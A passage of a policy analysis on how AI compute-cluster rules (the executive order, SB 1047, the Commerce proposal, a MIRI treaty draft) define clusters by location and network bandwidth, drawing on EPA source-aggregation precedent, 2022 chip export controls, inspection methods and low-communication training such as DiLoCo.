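| Two facilities in Minnesota (2010) | 3 miles | Daily transport of materials | One source |
| Brewery and the land that treats its waste (1996) | 6 miles | Brewery depends on the land | One source |
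| Pump station and production plant (1997) | 21.5 miles, across a lake | Channel that carries raw materials | One source |
| Mine and processing plant (1999) | 35 to 40 miles | Pipeline | Could be one source |

Summit Petroleum owned a plant in Michigan that removed hydrogen sulphide from natural gas. Its own pipelines brought the gas from about 100 wells, which were between 500 feet and eight miles from the plant. The plant could emit just under 100 tons of pollutants a year, and adding any one well's emissions would take it over the 100-ton limit. The EPA ruled that the plant and wells were a single source because they depended on each other to make one product.

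The agency argued in court that distance means little without a purpose, since a mile is short for someone driving but long for someone throwing a softball. The judges disagreed, two to one. They held that "adjacent" refers only to physical nearness, and that whether two places can work together is a separate question. They also pointed out that the EPA had considered and rejected a functional test when it wrote its regulations in 1980.

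Under the functional reading, operators gained nothing by placing facilities far apart, since a pipeline could make a mine and a plant 40 miles away count as a single source. But the reading helped owners of unrelated neighbouring facilities, such as the two gas terminals. It was slow to apply and its results were hard to predict. Summit asked the EPA for a decision in January 2005 and received the final answer in October 2010. In 1980, the agency had already feared that a functional test would involve it in "numerous, fine-grained analyses" (Idsal, 2019, *Interpreting "Adjacent" for New Source Review and Title V Source Determinations*).

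Under the court's reading, an operator could count facilities separately if they were far enough apart, even if they depended on one another completely. The judges did not say how far apart they had to be, and sent the case back for the EPA to decide whether Summit's facilities were near each other in the ordinary sense. The closest well was 500 feet away, and counting any one well with the plant would put the total over 100 tons, so Summit could have won the argument about the word's meaning and still needed a permit.

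The EPA then tried to apply the ruling only in the Sixth Circuit's states, but another appeals court stopped it in 2014 for treating regions differently. The agency eventually set a distance for one industry, oil and gas. Its *Source Determination for Certain Emission Units* (2016) counts facilities on separate plots together if they are within a quarter of a mile of each other and share equipment for processing or storage. The agency measures from the centre of the equipment because many well sites have no fence to mark a boundary. Commenters had proposed distances from 44 feet to a mile.

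The EPA had considered grouping everything within a quarter of a mile, plus more distant facilities that worked together closely enough. The MIRI draft also joins its two tests with "or". The EPA's final rule required both nearness and shared equipment, partly because states and companies objected to grouping independent wells. An operator can therefore keep a new well separate by drilling it just over a quarter of a mile away, or by drilling it closer and giving it its own tanks. One commenter had warned that even a rule based only on distance would let the industry avoid regulation as a major source.

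The agency also addressed chains, in which each site is close to the next but the first is far from the last. In its example of four sites, site A has storage tanks, and site B, less than a quarter of a mile away, sends its waste water to them, so A and B are one source. Site C is close to B but too far from A, so it remains separate even if it uses A's tanks. Site D is close to A and uses the tanks, so it joins A and B. The source can therefore add sites around the shared tanks, but it can't extend indefinitely from one neighbour to the next.

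For most other industries, Idsal, then acting head of the EPA's air office, adopted the court's view in 2019 and dropped the functional test. LexBlog, a legal news site, noted that the guidance set no fixed distance. State authorities with their own approved permit programmes could ignore it. Critics had already objected to a draft. The National Tribal Air Association's *Fact Sheet on EPA's Interpreting "Adjacent" for New Source Review* (2018) warned that treating facilities as separate would make them minor sources and spare them the strictest permits.

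Operators sometimes have an incentive to combine sites rather than separate them. Idsal describes operators who treated several facilities as one source so that a cut in emissions at one could offset an increase at another. Owners of computing clusters would do the same if a rule favored large sites, as the 2025 permitting order does.

A cluster rule could borrow the requirement of common control, which would deal with the three tenants in one building. The rest of the 2016 rule is harder to adapt. Its quarter-mile limit is reasonable for wells, but the centres of two large datacenter buildings on the same campus could be further apart than that. The condition on shared equipment is a worse fit, because two datacenters that train a model by exchanging corrections need to share only a cable, and the EPA keeps wells separate if they share only a pipeline.

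SB 1047 had no location condition, and machines could belong to the same cluster even if they were connected only through other machines. If long-distance links counted as datacenter networking, a cluster could in principle have extended across state lines along an operator's private fibre.

Physical distance is also a better test for pollution than for computing, for two reasons. First, emissions affect the air near where they occur, whereas distance affects a training run mainly through the delay and cost of the link. Second, when the EPA left small oil and gas sites out of its major-source permits, other emission standards still applied to them. Under the executive order, owners of sites left out of the cluster definition were covered by another rule only if they also trained large models.

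### Why large developers join sites

Developers usually spread training over several sites to get more electricity. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading AI supercomputer will need 9 gigawatts in 2030 if trends continue, more than any existing industrial facility uses. According to Epoch AI's October 2025 study *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, American grid operators take over 55 months to process a request to connect 200 megawatts or more. Utilities also worry that an AI company might fail and leave them with expensive power lines that nobody needs.

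The two-site example is realistic in this respect. Colossus needs about 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips. At the same ratio, 190,000 H100s would need 285 megawatts at one site, or about 140 at each of two, so a company might choose two sites simply to get connected to the grid sooner.

Other models besides GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 have been trained this way. According to Epoch AI, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby datacenter buildings, and in a May 2025 test NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two datacenters 1,000 kilometres apart.

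Microsoft has committed most explicitly to training across several sites. It has described a network meant "to enable large-scale distributed training across multiple, geographically diverse Azure regions" (Azure is its cloud business). In November 2025 it announced that it had connected a new site in Atlanta to its Fairwater site in Wisconsin to form one system. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel says that Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its datacenters.

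These examples show that large developers link sites, but they give a regulator little to measure. Kryś and colleagues note that the distances between the datacenters used for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 are not public. Without those distances, nobody outside the companies can tell whether either model's datacenters would have counted as one campus or one metropolitan area.

Kryś and colleagues call training "distributed" when a central entity coordinates all the sites, and "decentralised" when a community contributes the machines and nobody is in charge. Epoch AI calls both kinds decentralised. A single company controls each system described here, which makes it much easier to identify who must report.

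### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design

To test how far the approach could go, Epoch AI looked for spare electricity at gas power plants in the eastern United States and chose 23, each with between 300 and 800 megawatts to spare. The plant with the most, in Maryland, produces only 2 per cent of its annual capacity because it runs mainly when demand peaks. The design puts a datacenter next to each plant and connects them with 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Together the sites would use 10 gigawatts and hold about 3.7 million chips, which could do 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s.

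The researchers chose a hard case, a pretraining run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP on a model with 72 trillion parameters. At 30 per cent of the chips' maximum rate it would take about 100 days. The sites use data parallelism and exchange corrections after every step. The run uses 2,000 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads) in batches of 1.1 billion, so there are about 1.8 million steps, and each can take

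100 days ÷ 1.8 million ≈ 4.8 seconds

The question is how much time the exchange adds. The sites form a ring in which each passes data to its neighbours, and every link has to carry an amount of data equal to the size of the model. Light in fibre needs 5 microseconds per kilometre, so the full 4,800 kilometres adds 24 milliseconds. The data itself takes longer. With 16 bits for each parameter and links of 6 petabits per second (6 million Gbit/s), the transfer takes

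(72 × 10^12 × 16) ÷ (6 × 10^15) = 0.19 seconds

The total is about 0.22 seconds per step, which would lengthen the run by less than 5 per cent even if the chips stood idle during every exchange. An ordinary business internet connection of 10 Gbit/s would be far too slow, because in one second it could send the corrections for a model of only 560 million parameters.

A link of 6 petabits per second has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable, but on land it is cheap compared with the datacenters. Epoch AI estimates that the fibre would cost $290 million to buy and bury and the switches $120 million, for a total of $410 million. The buildings would cost about $90 billion and the servers more than $150 billion. Even at ten times the estimate, the network would add less than 2 per cent to the cost of the buildings and servers.

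The result depends heavily on the batch size. Larger batches mean fewer exchanges, but beyond a certain size they stop helping the model learn faster. Epoch AI extrapolated its figure of 1.1 billion tokens from smaller experiments, and the largest batch DeepSeek used for its V3 model was 63 million tokens. If 63 million were the limit, each step would take about 0.27 seconds. Adding a 0.22-second exchange to each step would lengthen the run from 100 days to about 180, unless the chips could compute and communicate at the same time or the links were much faster. The study also assumes that engineers can coordinate the machines within each site, which is already difficult.

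Epoch AI doesn't expect companies to prefer clusters that span several sites. More links mean more failures, and fibre that crosses state lines needs many permits. A single campus can also run any training method, including future ones that need more communication. Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt and to join sites for clusters above 10 gigawatts.

The low cost of a link at a smaller scale matters more for defining a cluster. Suppose the two sites with 95,000 H100s are 100 kilometres apart. At Epoch AI's prices, a trench with ten pairs of fibres and the switches for both ends would cost roughly $6 million. The link could carry Llama's 810 gigabytes of corrections in about 13 milliseconds, plus half a millisecond for the distance. The chips would cost about $5.9 billion at 2025 prices, so the owner could avoid a single-site definition for around 0.1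 per cent of the chips' cost.

### Which definitions would cover them

The table shows whether each system would count as one cluster, regardless of its size. The executive order could fit either of the first two columns, depending on what "a single datacenter" means. It also required a fast network. The network column represents SB 1047 and the 2024 Commerce proposal.

| System | One building | One campus | Within 50 miles | Fast network, any location | MIRI draft |
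|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5, in nearby buildings | Separate | Depends on the property | One cluster | One cluster if the links are fast enough | One cluster |
| Google's sites in Iowa and Nebraska | Separate | Separate | Probably one cluster | Depends on the links between sites | One cluster if joined |
| Microsoft's sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta | Separate | Separate | Separate | Depends on the links between sites | One cluster |
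| NVIDIA's test over 1,000 kilometres | Separate | Separate | Separate | Depends on the links between sites | One cluster |
| Epoch AI's 23 sites | Separate | Separate | Separate | Depends on the links between sites | One cluster |

No distance limit works for all of these systems. A 50-mile radius would include Google's regional groups but exclude Microsoft's network, and a radius large enough for Microsoft's would cover much of the eastern United States. The definitions that work either drop the location condition or, like the MIRI draft, make it one of several ways to qualify.

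A system split across several sites can still fall under the rule. The smallest of Epoch AI's 23 sites would use 300 megawatts and, at the study's rate, perform about 6 × 10^20 FLOP/s, six times the executive order's threshold, so the owner would have had to report every site. To get below the threshold, it would have had to divide the same 10 gigawatts among more than 200 sites of less than 50 megawatts each. The order would not have covered the company with 190,000 H100s, which had about a hundredth of the computing power.

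Even with 23 reports, officials would not have known that the sites formed one system, because the order did not ask about connections between sites. If it had asked owners to list the sites each cluster was connected to, officials could have worked out the total for Epoch AI's network. The question would not have helped with the two smaller sites, because their owner did not have to file a report.

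## The networking test and which links count

Without a location condition, the two 95,000-H100 sites count as one cluster only if the connection between them passes the networking test. The executive order, SB 1047 and the Commerce proposal each give a speed, but none specifies how to measure it or which cables to include.

### Clusters as a graph

The test is easiest to apply as a graph in which each machine is a point, and a line joins two machines only if the link between them is faster than the limit. A cluster is a group of points in which the lines lead from any point to any other, directly or through other points. The last step is to add up the computing rates of the machines in each group and compare the total with the size threshold.

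Suppose a company has 120,000 H100s in one datacenter, half in each of two halls. Each hall holds 7,500 eight-chip servers on a 400 Gbit/s network and can do 5.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Neither hall reaches the executive order's threshold of 10^20 alone, but together they reach 1.19 × 10^20. The table shows how the result depends on the cables between the halls. The last column shows how long those cables would take to carry Llama's 810 gigabytes of corrections.

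| Cables between the halls | Total capacity | Result under the executive order | Time for 810 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 400 Gbit/s | 400 Gbit/s | One cluster, reportable | 16 seconds |
| One at 100 Gbit/s | 100 Gbit/s | Two clusters, neither reportable | 65 seconds |
| 100 at 100 Gbit/s each | 10,000 Gbit/s | Two clusters, neither reportable | 0.65 seconds |

A single 400 Gbit/s cable between the two halls makes all 15,000 servers one cluster, because every server in one hall then has a fast route to every server in the other. A cable at exactly 100 Gbit/s leaves the halls separate, because the order covers only faster links. A hundred 100 Gbit/s cables also leave them separate, even though together they carry 25 times as much data as the 400 Gbit/s cable.

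The anomaly arises because the test considers one route at a time. A route is only as fast as its slowest link, so two machines belong together if the best route between them satisfies

max over routes (min over links of bandwidth) > limit

Because training software can use many routes at once, a better measure would be the maximum flow between two machines, which is the most data per second that one could send the other over all available routes while the rest of the network was idle. With a hundred cables between the halls, a server with eight 400 Gbit/s ports could send 3,200 Gbit/s to a server in the other hall, so the halls would count as one cluster.

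A rule based on maximum flow would still put each machine in exactly one cluster. If machine A can send data to B faster than the limit, and B can do the same to C, then A can also send data to C faster than the limit. But a single fast cable could merge two large groups. For example, if two companies in neighbouring halls installed a 400 Gbit/s link for backups, their machines could become one cluster.

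Servers in a large cluster usually connect through switches, which pass data between them, so the graph needs a point with no computing power for each switch. According to *Wafer-scale Computing* (2023), a survey of research on very large chips, operators of NVIDIA clusters usually arrange the switches in a "fat tree", which lets every node reach any other at full bandwidth. In cheaper networks, servers share bandwidth. If 32 servers with 400 Gbit/s links share one 400 Gbit/s cable to the rest of the datacenter, every link passes the executive order's test, but each server gets only 12.5 Gbit/s when all 32 send data over that cable at once.

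### Measuring the speed of a link

An H100 server usually has eight network ports, one for each chip. Suppose two servers connect through eight cables, and their owner has set each port to 100 Gbit/s although the equipment can run at 400. The connection then has at least four possible bandwidths: 100 or 400 Gbit/s for a single port, and 800 or 3,200 Gbit/s for all eight together.

| What the owner counts | Bandwidth | Over 100 Gbit/s? | Over 300 Gbit/s? |
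|---|---|---|---|
| One cable, one direction, as configured | 100 Gbit/s | No | No |
| One cable, both directions, as configured | 200 Gbit/s | Yes | No |
| One cable, one direction, at the installed maximum | 400 Gbit/s | Yes | Yes |
| All eight cables, one direction, as configured | 800 Gbit/s | Yes | Yes |

A network link can carry data both ways at its full rated speed, so its total speed depends on whether one direction or both are counted. Engineers normally quote datacenter network speeds in one direction, but chip makers often add the two directions together for the links inside a server. The executive order specifies neither convention, so an owner with 100 Gbit/s cables, which carry 200 Gbit/s counting both directions, could not be certain that they fell outside the definition.

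The choice between installed and configured speed is harder. An operator can change a port's speed with a software command, so if only the configured speed counts, an owner can slow the network before filing a report and restore it afterwards. Counting the installed speed makes an owner report a capability it may never use, but the result does not change from day to day. The executive order measured computing by its "theoretical maximum", which suggests that its drafters cared about capability, but they did not apply that phrase to the network.

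Whether the test counts bandwidth by port or by server also changes which generations of hardware qualify. Servers with NVIDIA's older A100 chips typically have eight 200 Gbit/s ports for training traffic. Each port falls below the Commerce proposal's 300 Gbit/s threshold, but the server's total of 1,600 Gbit/s is well above it.

### Networks that split their ports

Network designers have a good reason to divide fast ports into slower links. A switch can handle only so much traffic, so slower links let it serve more machines. Broadcom's Tomahawk 6, a switch chip that the company began shipping in June 2025, can run 64 ports at 1,600 Gbit/s or 512 ports at 200 Gbit/s. A fat tree with two layers of switches, each with k ports, can connect k²/2 machines at full bandwidth:

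64² ÷ 2 = 2,048, but 512² ÷ 2 = 131,072

To take advantage of this, a designer builds eight separate networks, or planes, and connects each chip to all of them at 200 Gbit/s. Each chip still has 1,600 Gbit/s in total, the network speed of NVIDIA's Rubin. A cluster of 131,072 Rubin chips could do 5.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, five times the executive order's threshold, with no network link faster than the Commerce proposal's 300 Gbit/s. If the test were applied to each cable separately, nothing larger than a single machine would count as a cluster.

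The executive order's lower limit would have covered those 200 Gbit/s links. But an owner of Blackwell Ultra chips, which have 800 Gbit/s of network bandwidth each, could split every port into eight links of exactly 100 Gbit/s and avoid that limit too. Multi-plane networks are already in commercial use. Oracle announced one for its largest AI clusters in October 2025. A per-cable limit would so exclude some owners who weren't trying to avoid it. Adding up the links between machines, or using maximum flow, would count a split port at its full speed.

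### Which links are "data center networking"

The executive order and the draft Commerce regulation count only "data center networking", which neither defines. Engineers often use the term for the network between servers or racks and treat the much faster links inside a rack as part of the computer, which would make a rack of 72 chips one machine.

The boundary between networks inside a node and networks between nodes is becoming less clear. *Ascend to Science* (2026) describes a system built from Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, with four chips in each node. A network called HCCS connects the chips within a node and also links them to other nodes, alongside a separate network for traffic between nodes. If a rule excluded HCCS as internal wiring, it would leave out some of the fastest connections between nodes. Counting HCCS would also bring in the wiring inside each node, but this would rarely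 change the result because a node's chips belong to the same cluster anyway.

DeepSeek's network shows what can go wrong if a rule treats each chip as a separate point. In a 2025 account of its hardware, the Chinese developer described eight-chip servers in which each chip has its own network card and network plane. The first chip in each server connects to the first chips in other servers, the second to the second chips, and so on. Data can cross between planes over links inside a server. If those links do not count as datacenter networking, the graph divides into eight clusters, each with one chip from every server. Treating each server as a single point gives one cluster instead.

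Links between sites raise the same question. Operators can plug a long-range optical module into an ordinary switch port and run 400 Gbit/s over about 100 kilometres of fibre. The port may be identical to one that serves the next rack. The industry calls such connections "data center interconnect", so an owner could argue that they are not data center networking. The Commerce notice also uses the plain term "networking", which leaves less room for that argument.

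A rule could avoid the phrase by counting any link that can carry data between AI chips housed in separate cases, whatever the link's technology or length. Links inside a case would not need to count, because the rule would treat each case as one machine. The MIRI draft takes a similar approach but has a different problem.

### The two readings of 25 Gbit/s

Chips meet the draft's networking test if their aggregate bandwidth is above 25 Gbit/s. Scher and colleagues define aggregate bandwidth as "the sum of bandwidth between distinct hosts/chassis". A host is a server, and a chassis is the case that holds it. It is unclear from this definition whether the sum is for each pair of hosts or for the whole network.

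Suppose 251 sites each have a 100 Mbit/s internet connection. Summed over the whole network, they have

251 × 0.1 = 25.1 Gbit/s

which is over the limit. Taken link by link, none of them has more than 0.1 Gbit/s, so the network would have to be 250 times as fast to qualify. There is also room to argue about the whole-network sum. If an inspector counted every pair of sites as a separate 100 Mbit/s connection, 23 sites would be enough, because they form 253 pairs. That would count each site's single internet line 22 times.

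Scher and colleagues set the figure above home internet speeds to exempt ordinary people, and the narrower reading fits that purpose. Adding up speeds across the whole network would defeat it, because 439 homes with the average American upload speed of 57 Mbit/s would together pass the limit. Each home would need less than 4 per cent of an H100 for the group to exceed 16 H100-equivalents. The comparison with home internet is also becoming less reliable, since the American provider Ziply Fiber began selling a 50 Gbit/s home connection in 2024.

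The wider reading's one advantage is that it covers some training runs spread over many small sites. Rahman models runs on 34, 101 and 625 sites, each with a 100 Mbit/s connection. Their total bandwidths are 3.4, 10.1 and 62.5 Gbit/s, so only the largest would exceed 25 Gbit/s. The draft's joint-use test would cover all three without any bandwidth calculation if inspectors could show the sites were working together.

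The choice of reading therefore matters most for owners whose machines are in different buildings and do not work on the same job. For example, a university might have one eight-chip H100 server in each of three departments and a 10 Gbit/s connection to each building, for a total of 24 H100s and 30 Gbit/s. These servers are a covered chip cluster under the whole-network sum, but under the pairwise sum they are covered only if the whole campus counts as one location. The draft could settle this by defining bandwidth as the highest rate at which any one host can send data to another.

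Neither the executive order nor the Commerce notice in the Federal Register gives a reason for its figure, but standard Ethernet speeds suggest the effect of each. Equipment is sold at 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 Gbit/s, so in practice "over 100" means 200 or more and "over 300" means 400 or more. Raising the threshold from 100 to 300 would have excluded 200 Gbit/s networks and little else.

### The 2022 limit on chip-to-chip bandwidth

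Export controls provide the closest real trial of a bandwidth limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it was fast enough at arithmetic and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. The executive order a year later likewise required a cluster to meet both its computing and networking tests.

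The bandwidth condition was more precise than the ones for clusters. Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's guide to the new controls, records that it applied to the total "over all inputs and outputs", so it counted both directions, but excluded links to volatile memory, which loses its contents without power. The condition also covered chips that "are programmable to have" the stated speed, so a seller could not get below the limit with a software setting. Even so, one commenter asked the bureau to explain how to calculate the rate.

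NVIDIA responded by slowing the links. The A100 had a chip-to-chip bandwidth of exactly 600 GB/s, and in November 2022 the company confirmed that it was selling a version for China, the A800, with 400 GB/s. It told Reuters that buyers could not program the chip to exceed the limit. The H800 followed in 2023, with 400 GB/s instead of the H100's 900. Both chips did the arithmetic used for AI as fast as the originals.

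The bureau dropped the bandwidth condition after a year. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it wrote that some chips outside the 2022 limits "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". In a separate summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that it had removed "interconnect bandwidth" and cited public comments, recent technological developments and the earlier rule's effect on national security. (The Federal Register notice is inconsistent on this point. In reply to the commenter who wanted a definition, the bureau wrote that it was keeping the transfer-rate condition, but the new limits it describes do not contain one.)

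Under the new rule, a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 was enough to restrict a datacenter chip, whatever its bandwidth. This covered both the A100 and the A800, which have a TPP of about 4,990. To stop buyers from combining more, smaller chips instead, the bureau added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 could now need a licence if its density was high enough. In effect, the bureau replaced a limit on bandwidth with a second limit on computing, partly because it expected buyers to connect whatever chips they could get. It published the rule on 25 October 2023, five days before President Biden signed the executive order, which had its own networking test.

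DeepSeek's V3 model shows what the slower chips could do. The company reported in December 2024 that it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, using about 2.79 million chip-hours, or 57 days on the whole cluster. Rahman puts the computation at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Each chip therefore averaged

(3.3 × 10^24) ÷ (2.79 × 10^6 × 3,600) ≈ 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s

which is a third of an H100's maximum in 16-bit arithmetic, or a sixth of its maximum in the 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used for much of the work. Scher and colleagues place V3 near the state of the art as late as August 2025.

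The slower links did make training harder. DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism, a method that divides the arithmetic of a single layer among several chips and depends heavily on the links inside a server. It wrote its own communication software and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to run it. V3 activates only some of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek restricted the selection so that each token's data went to at most four servers. Some of this work would have been worthwhile on any hardware, so it is hard to tell how much extra work the slower links caused.

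A theoretical estimate suggests a larger penalty than DeepSeek's experience does. *Wafer-scale Computing* modelled the training of GPT-3 on 16,384 H100s in groups of 256, and found that raising the speed of the links within each group from 900 to 2,000 GB/s would cut training time by 36.9 per cent. On the same figures, slowing those links from 900 to 400 GB/s would make training take about 84 per cent longer, if only the time spent on them changes. But this calculation assumes a fixed training method, whereas DeepSeek changed its method to suit its chips, and an owner facing a bandwidth limit on clusters could do the same.

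The trial is limited evidence. Even at 400 GB/s, an H800's links within a server are about four times as fast in each direction as a 400 Gbit/s datacenter link, and the export rule did not slow DeepSeek's network between servers. It is also unclear how typical DeepSeek was. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only about 2 per cent of the chips NVIDIA designed for sale in China. The trial is better evidence of how quickly a manufacturer can respond to a threshold. NVIDIA needed only weeks to announce a product under the 600 GB/s limit, although changing a chip is much harder than changing the cables or port settings in a datacenter.

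### How inspectors could check a network

An inspector would start with the owner's records. The MIRI draft would require governments to register the connections between chips in every covered cluster, along with the chips' location, type and quantity, within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. They would update the register at least every 90 days. Software could draw the graph from a complete network map and find the clusters in seconds, even for a very large site, but it would be harder to establish that the map is complete.

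On site, inspectors can compare the map with the equipment. The modules at the ends of optical cables carry model numbers that show their maximum speed, and switches record which ports are active, how fast they run and which devices they connect to. A fat tree with three layers of switches needs about three cables for each chip, so a cluster of 100,000 H100s would have around 300,000 cables, which would take a long time to check by hand. Inspectors would have to rely on random samples and on the switches' records, which the owner's staff could alter.

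Proving that two groups of machines are connected is much easier than proving that they are separate. One fast route is enough to show a connection, and an inspector can confirm it by timing a data transfer. To show that the groups are separate, the inspector has to account for every cable that leaves one of them. A slow transfer proves little, because the owner may have reduced the speed for the visit. Accounting for the cables is easier when the groups are in different buildings, because cables leave a building through a few ducts. A networking test is therefore easier to enforce if the rule also identifies buildings or sites, even if it doesn't require machines to share one.

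The speed of a fibre link between sites is difficult to judge by inspecting the cable alone, because the same cable might carry 100 Gbit/s one month and many times that the next. The inspector would need to examine the equipment at both ends and return after any upgrade. A commenter on the 2022 export rules similarly warned that the operator of a Chinese supercomputer could quietly upgrade it after the seller had checked it.

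Between visits, a foreign government would have little evidence. Satellites can photograph the buildings and sometimes the trenches between them, but they can't measure traffic in a cable. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude more generally in *Verification for International AI Governance* that one state can't reliably learn the details of another's computing without that state's cooperation. They propose building special-purpose verification hardware and installing it in datacenters. Such a device on each cable leaving a site could record or cap the cable's traffic. In their judgment, states could not verify rules on datacenter computing today, but could after five years of serious effort.

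The proposals also assume that developers will be able to train large models across many datacenters with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small sites as well as large ones. If this is correct, finding the sites will be a bigger problem than measuring the cables between them, because inspectors can't check the network of a site they don't know exists.

### Faster networks and fixed limits

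Network speeds have risen with each generation of chips. The table compares each chip's usual datacenter network speed with its computing rate.

| Chip | 16-bit rate | Network speed per chip | Network speed per trillion FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 312 trillion FLOP/s | 200 Gbit/s | 0.64 Gbit/s |
| H100 (2022) | 990 trillion FLOP/s | 400 Gbit/s | 0.40 Gbit/s |
| Rubin (2026) | 4,000 trillion FLOP/s | 1,600 Gbit/s | 0.40 Gbit/s |

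The executive order's 100 Gbit/s threshold is half the speed of an A100's network connection and a sixteenth of a Rubin's. A fixed limit excludes fewer machines as network speeds rise, and ordinary cloud servers with 200 or 400 Gbit/s connections now pass a test that once singled out specialised clusters. The size threshold still excludes small groups of these servers, but a cloud company's whole datacenter could count as one cluster because all its servers share a fast network.

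A speed limit that rises with chip performance would go out of date more slowly. At 0.1 Gbit/s per trillion FLOP/s, a link would have to exceed 99 Gbit/s to count between H100s and 400 Gbit/s to count between Rubins. But this ratio would make the test harder to apply to networks with several kinds of chip, and a Rubin owner could use 400 Gbit/s links without having them counted, even though the same links would count between H100s.

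Regulators could instead revise the number from time to time. The Commerce Department had instructions to do so, and the technical body in the MIRI draft could propose changes to the treaty's technical definitions. The head of that body has emergency powers over training thresholds, cluster sizes and the boundaries of restricted research, but not over bandwidth. A change to the 25 Gbit/s figure might therefore have to wait for the United States and China to agree.

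It is also unclear whether a revision should raise or lower the limit. Faster equipment is a reason to raise it, so that it still distinguishes training clusters from ordinary datacenters, but better training methods reduce the bandwidth a training run needs, which is a reason to lower it. Rahman's modelled runs use connections at a thousandth of the executive order's limit and a 250th of MIRI's, and a limit that low would cover much of the internet.

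## Training across many sites below the threshold

A limit on network speed identifies training clusters only if training needs links faster than the limit. Take a model with 400 billion parameters, roughly the size of Llama 3.1-405B. In 16-bit numbers each parameter's correction takes up two bytes, so a full set comes to

400 × 10^9 × 2 bytes = 800 GB

| Connection | Time to send 800 GB |
|---|---|
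| 100 Gbit/s | 64 seconds |
| 100 Mbit/s | 17.8 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s with 150-fold compression | 7 minutes |

The traditional method repeats this exchange after every training step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the training of DeepSeek's V3 at about 235,000 steps. At 17.8 hours each, that many exchanges would take nearly 480 years. Low-communication training compresses the data and exchanges it less often. Compression alone would cut the total to a little over three years, and also exchanging data only after every 30th step would cut it to 39 days.

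### How DiLoCo works

The best-known version is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which a group led by Arthur Douillard of Google DeepMind published in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy for a fixed number of steps, H, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The result, called an outer gradient, records how far the H steps moved the model.
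4. The sites average their outer gradients.
5. A second procedure, the outer optimiser, applies the average to the old parameters, and every site begins the next round from the result.

With M copies, where θ stands for the parameters, steps 3 to 5 are

Δ = (1/M) × sum over copies of (θ_old − θ_copy)

θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_old, Δ)

The outer optimiser carries over part of the change from earlier rounds, which gives a much better model than averaging the copies alone.

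If H is 30, the sites send a thirtieth as much data in total, but they still send 800 GB at once each time they synchronize. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments, sends each at a different step, and lets the chips continue training while the data travels. The sites still have to keep pace with one another, so one slow or broken site can hold up the rest.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains at its own speed without waiting for the others. A central program collects one fragment of the model at a time from the learners that are ready, allowing a short grace period for late ones. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more data, then sends the updated fragment to every learner. In the experiments, the model had 24 fragments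 and the learners exchanged one at every step, so each fragment was exchanged once every 24 steps.

A training run of this kind continues if a learner drops out, so shutting down one site would not stop it. The learners can also use different chips, so a register that covered only the newest chips could miss part of a run. In one test on a 2-billion-parameter model, half the learners used one generation of Google's chips and half used another, and the slowest learners were 18 per cent behind the fastest before the researchers added further variation. The model scored about as well as one from a run in which every learner waited for the slowest.

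### Bandwidth needs compared with the legal limits

In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) simulated how much bandwidth training Llama's 405-billion-parameter model would need to keep chips computing 95 per cent of the time, assuming each step takes 26 seconds. The last column shows which of the networking tests discussed so far a link of that speed would meet.

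| Steps between exchanges | Bandwidth needed | Networking tests met |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (traditional method) | 324 Gbit/s | Commerce proposal, executive order, MIRI draft |
| 10 | 184 Gbit/s | Executive order, MIRI draft |
| 50 | 60 Gbit/s | MIRI draft |
| 100 | 34 Gbit/s | MIRI draft |
| 300 | 13 Gbit/s | None |

The limits in all three texts suit the traditional method fairly well. A developer who exchanges data every 50 steps no longer needs links that meet the American tests, and one who waits 300 steps doesn't need links that meet MIRI's either. These figures assume no compression. In a similar simulation for a 5-billion-parameter model at eight datacenters, Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that the traditional method needed 198 Gbit/s and their own method needed 3.3 Gbit/s. Sending 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers reduced that to 0.84 Gbit/s.

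A real run supports the simulations. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, more than 20 times faster than conventional methods could have done it. That comparison favors the new method, because the team did not try to reserve extra bandwidth for the conventional one, as a developer planning a large conventional run would. The eight learners described in the paper trained about as fast as they would have in a single datacenter. The paper reports this run's speed but not the quality of the resulting model.

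### What the saving costs in quality

Copies of a model that train separately drift apart, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. Charles and colleagues measured this effect by training models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using one to eight copies that exchanged data every 30 steps. They compared evaluation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. With eight copies, evaluation loss was 3.9 per cent higher than with the traditional method for the smallest model, but 1.1 per cent higher for the largest.

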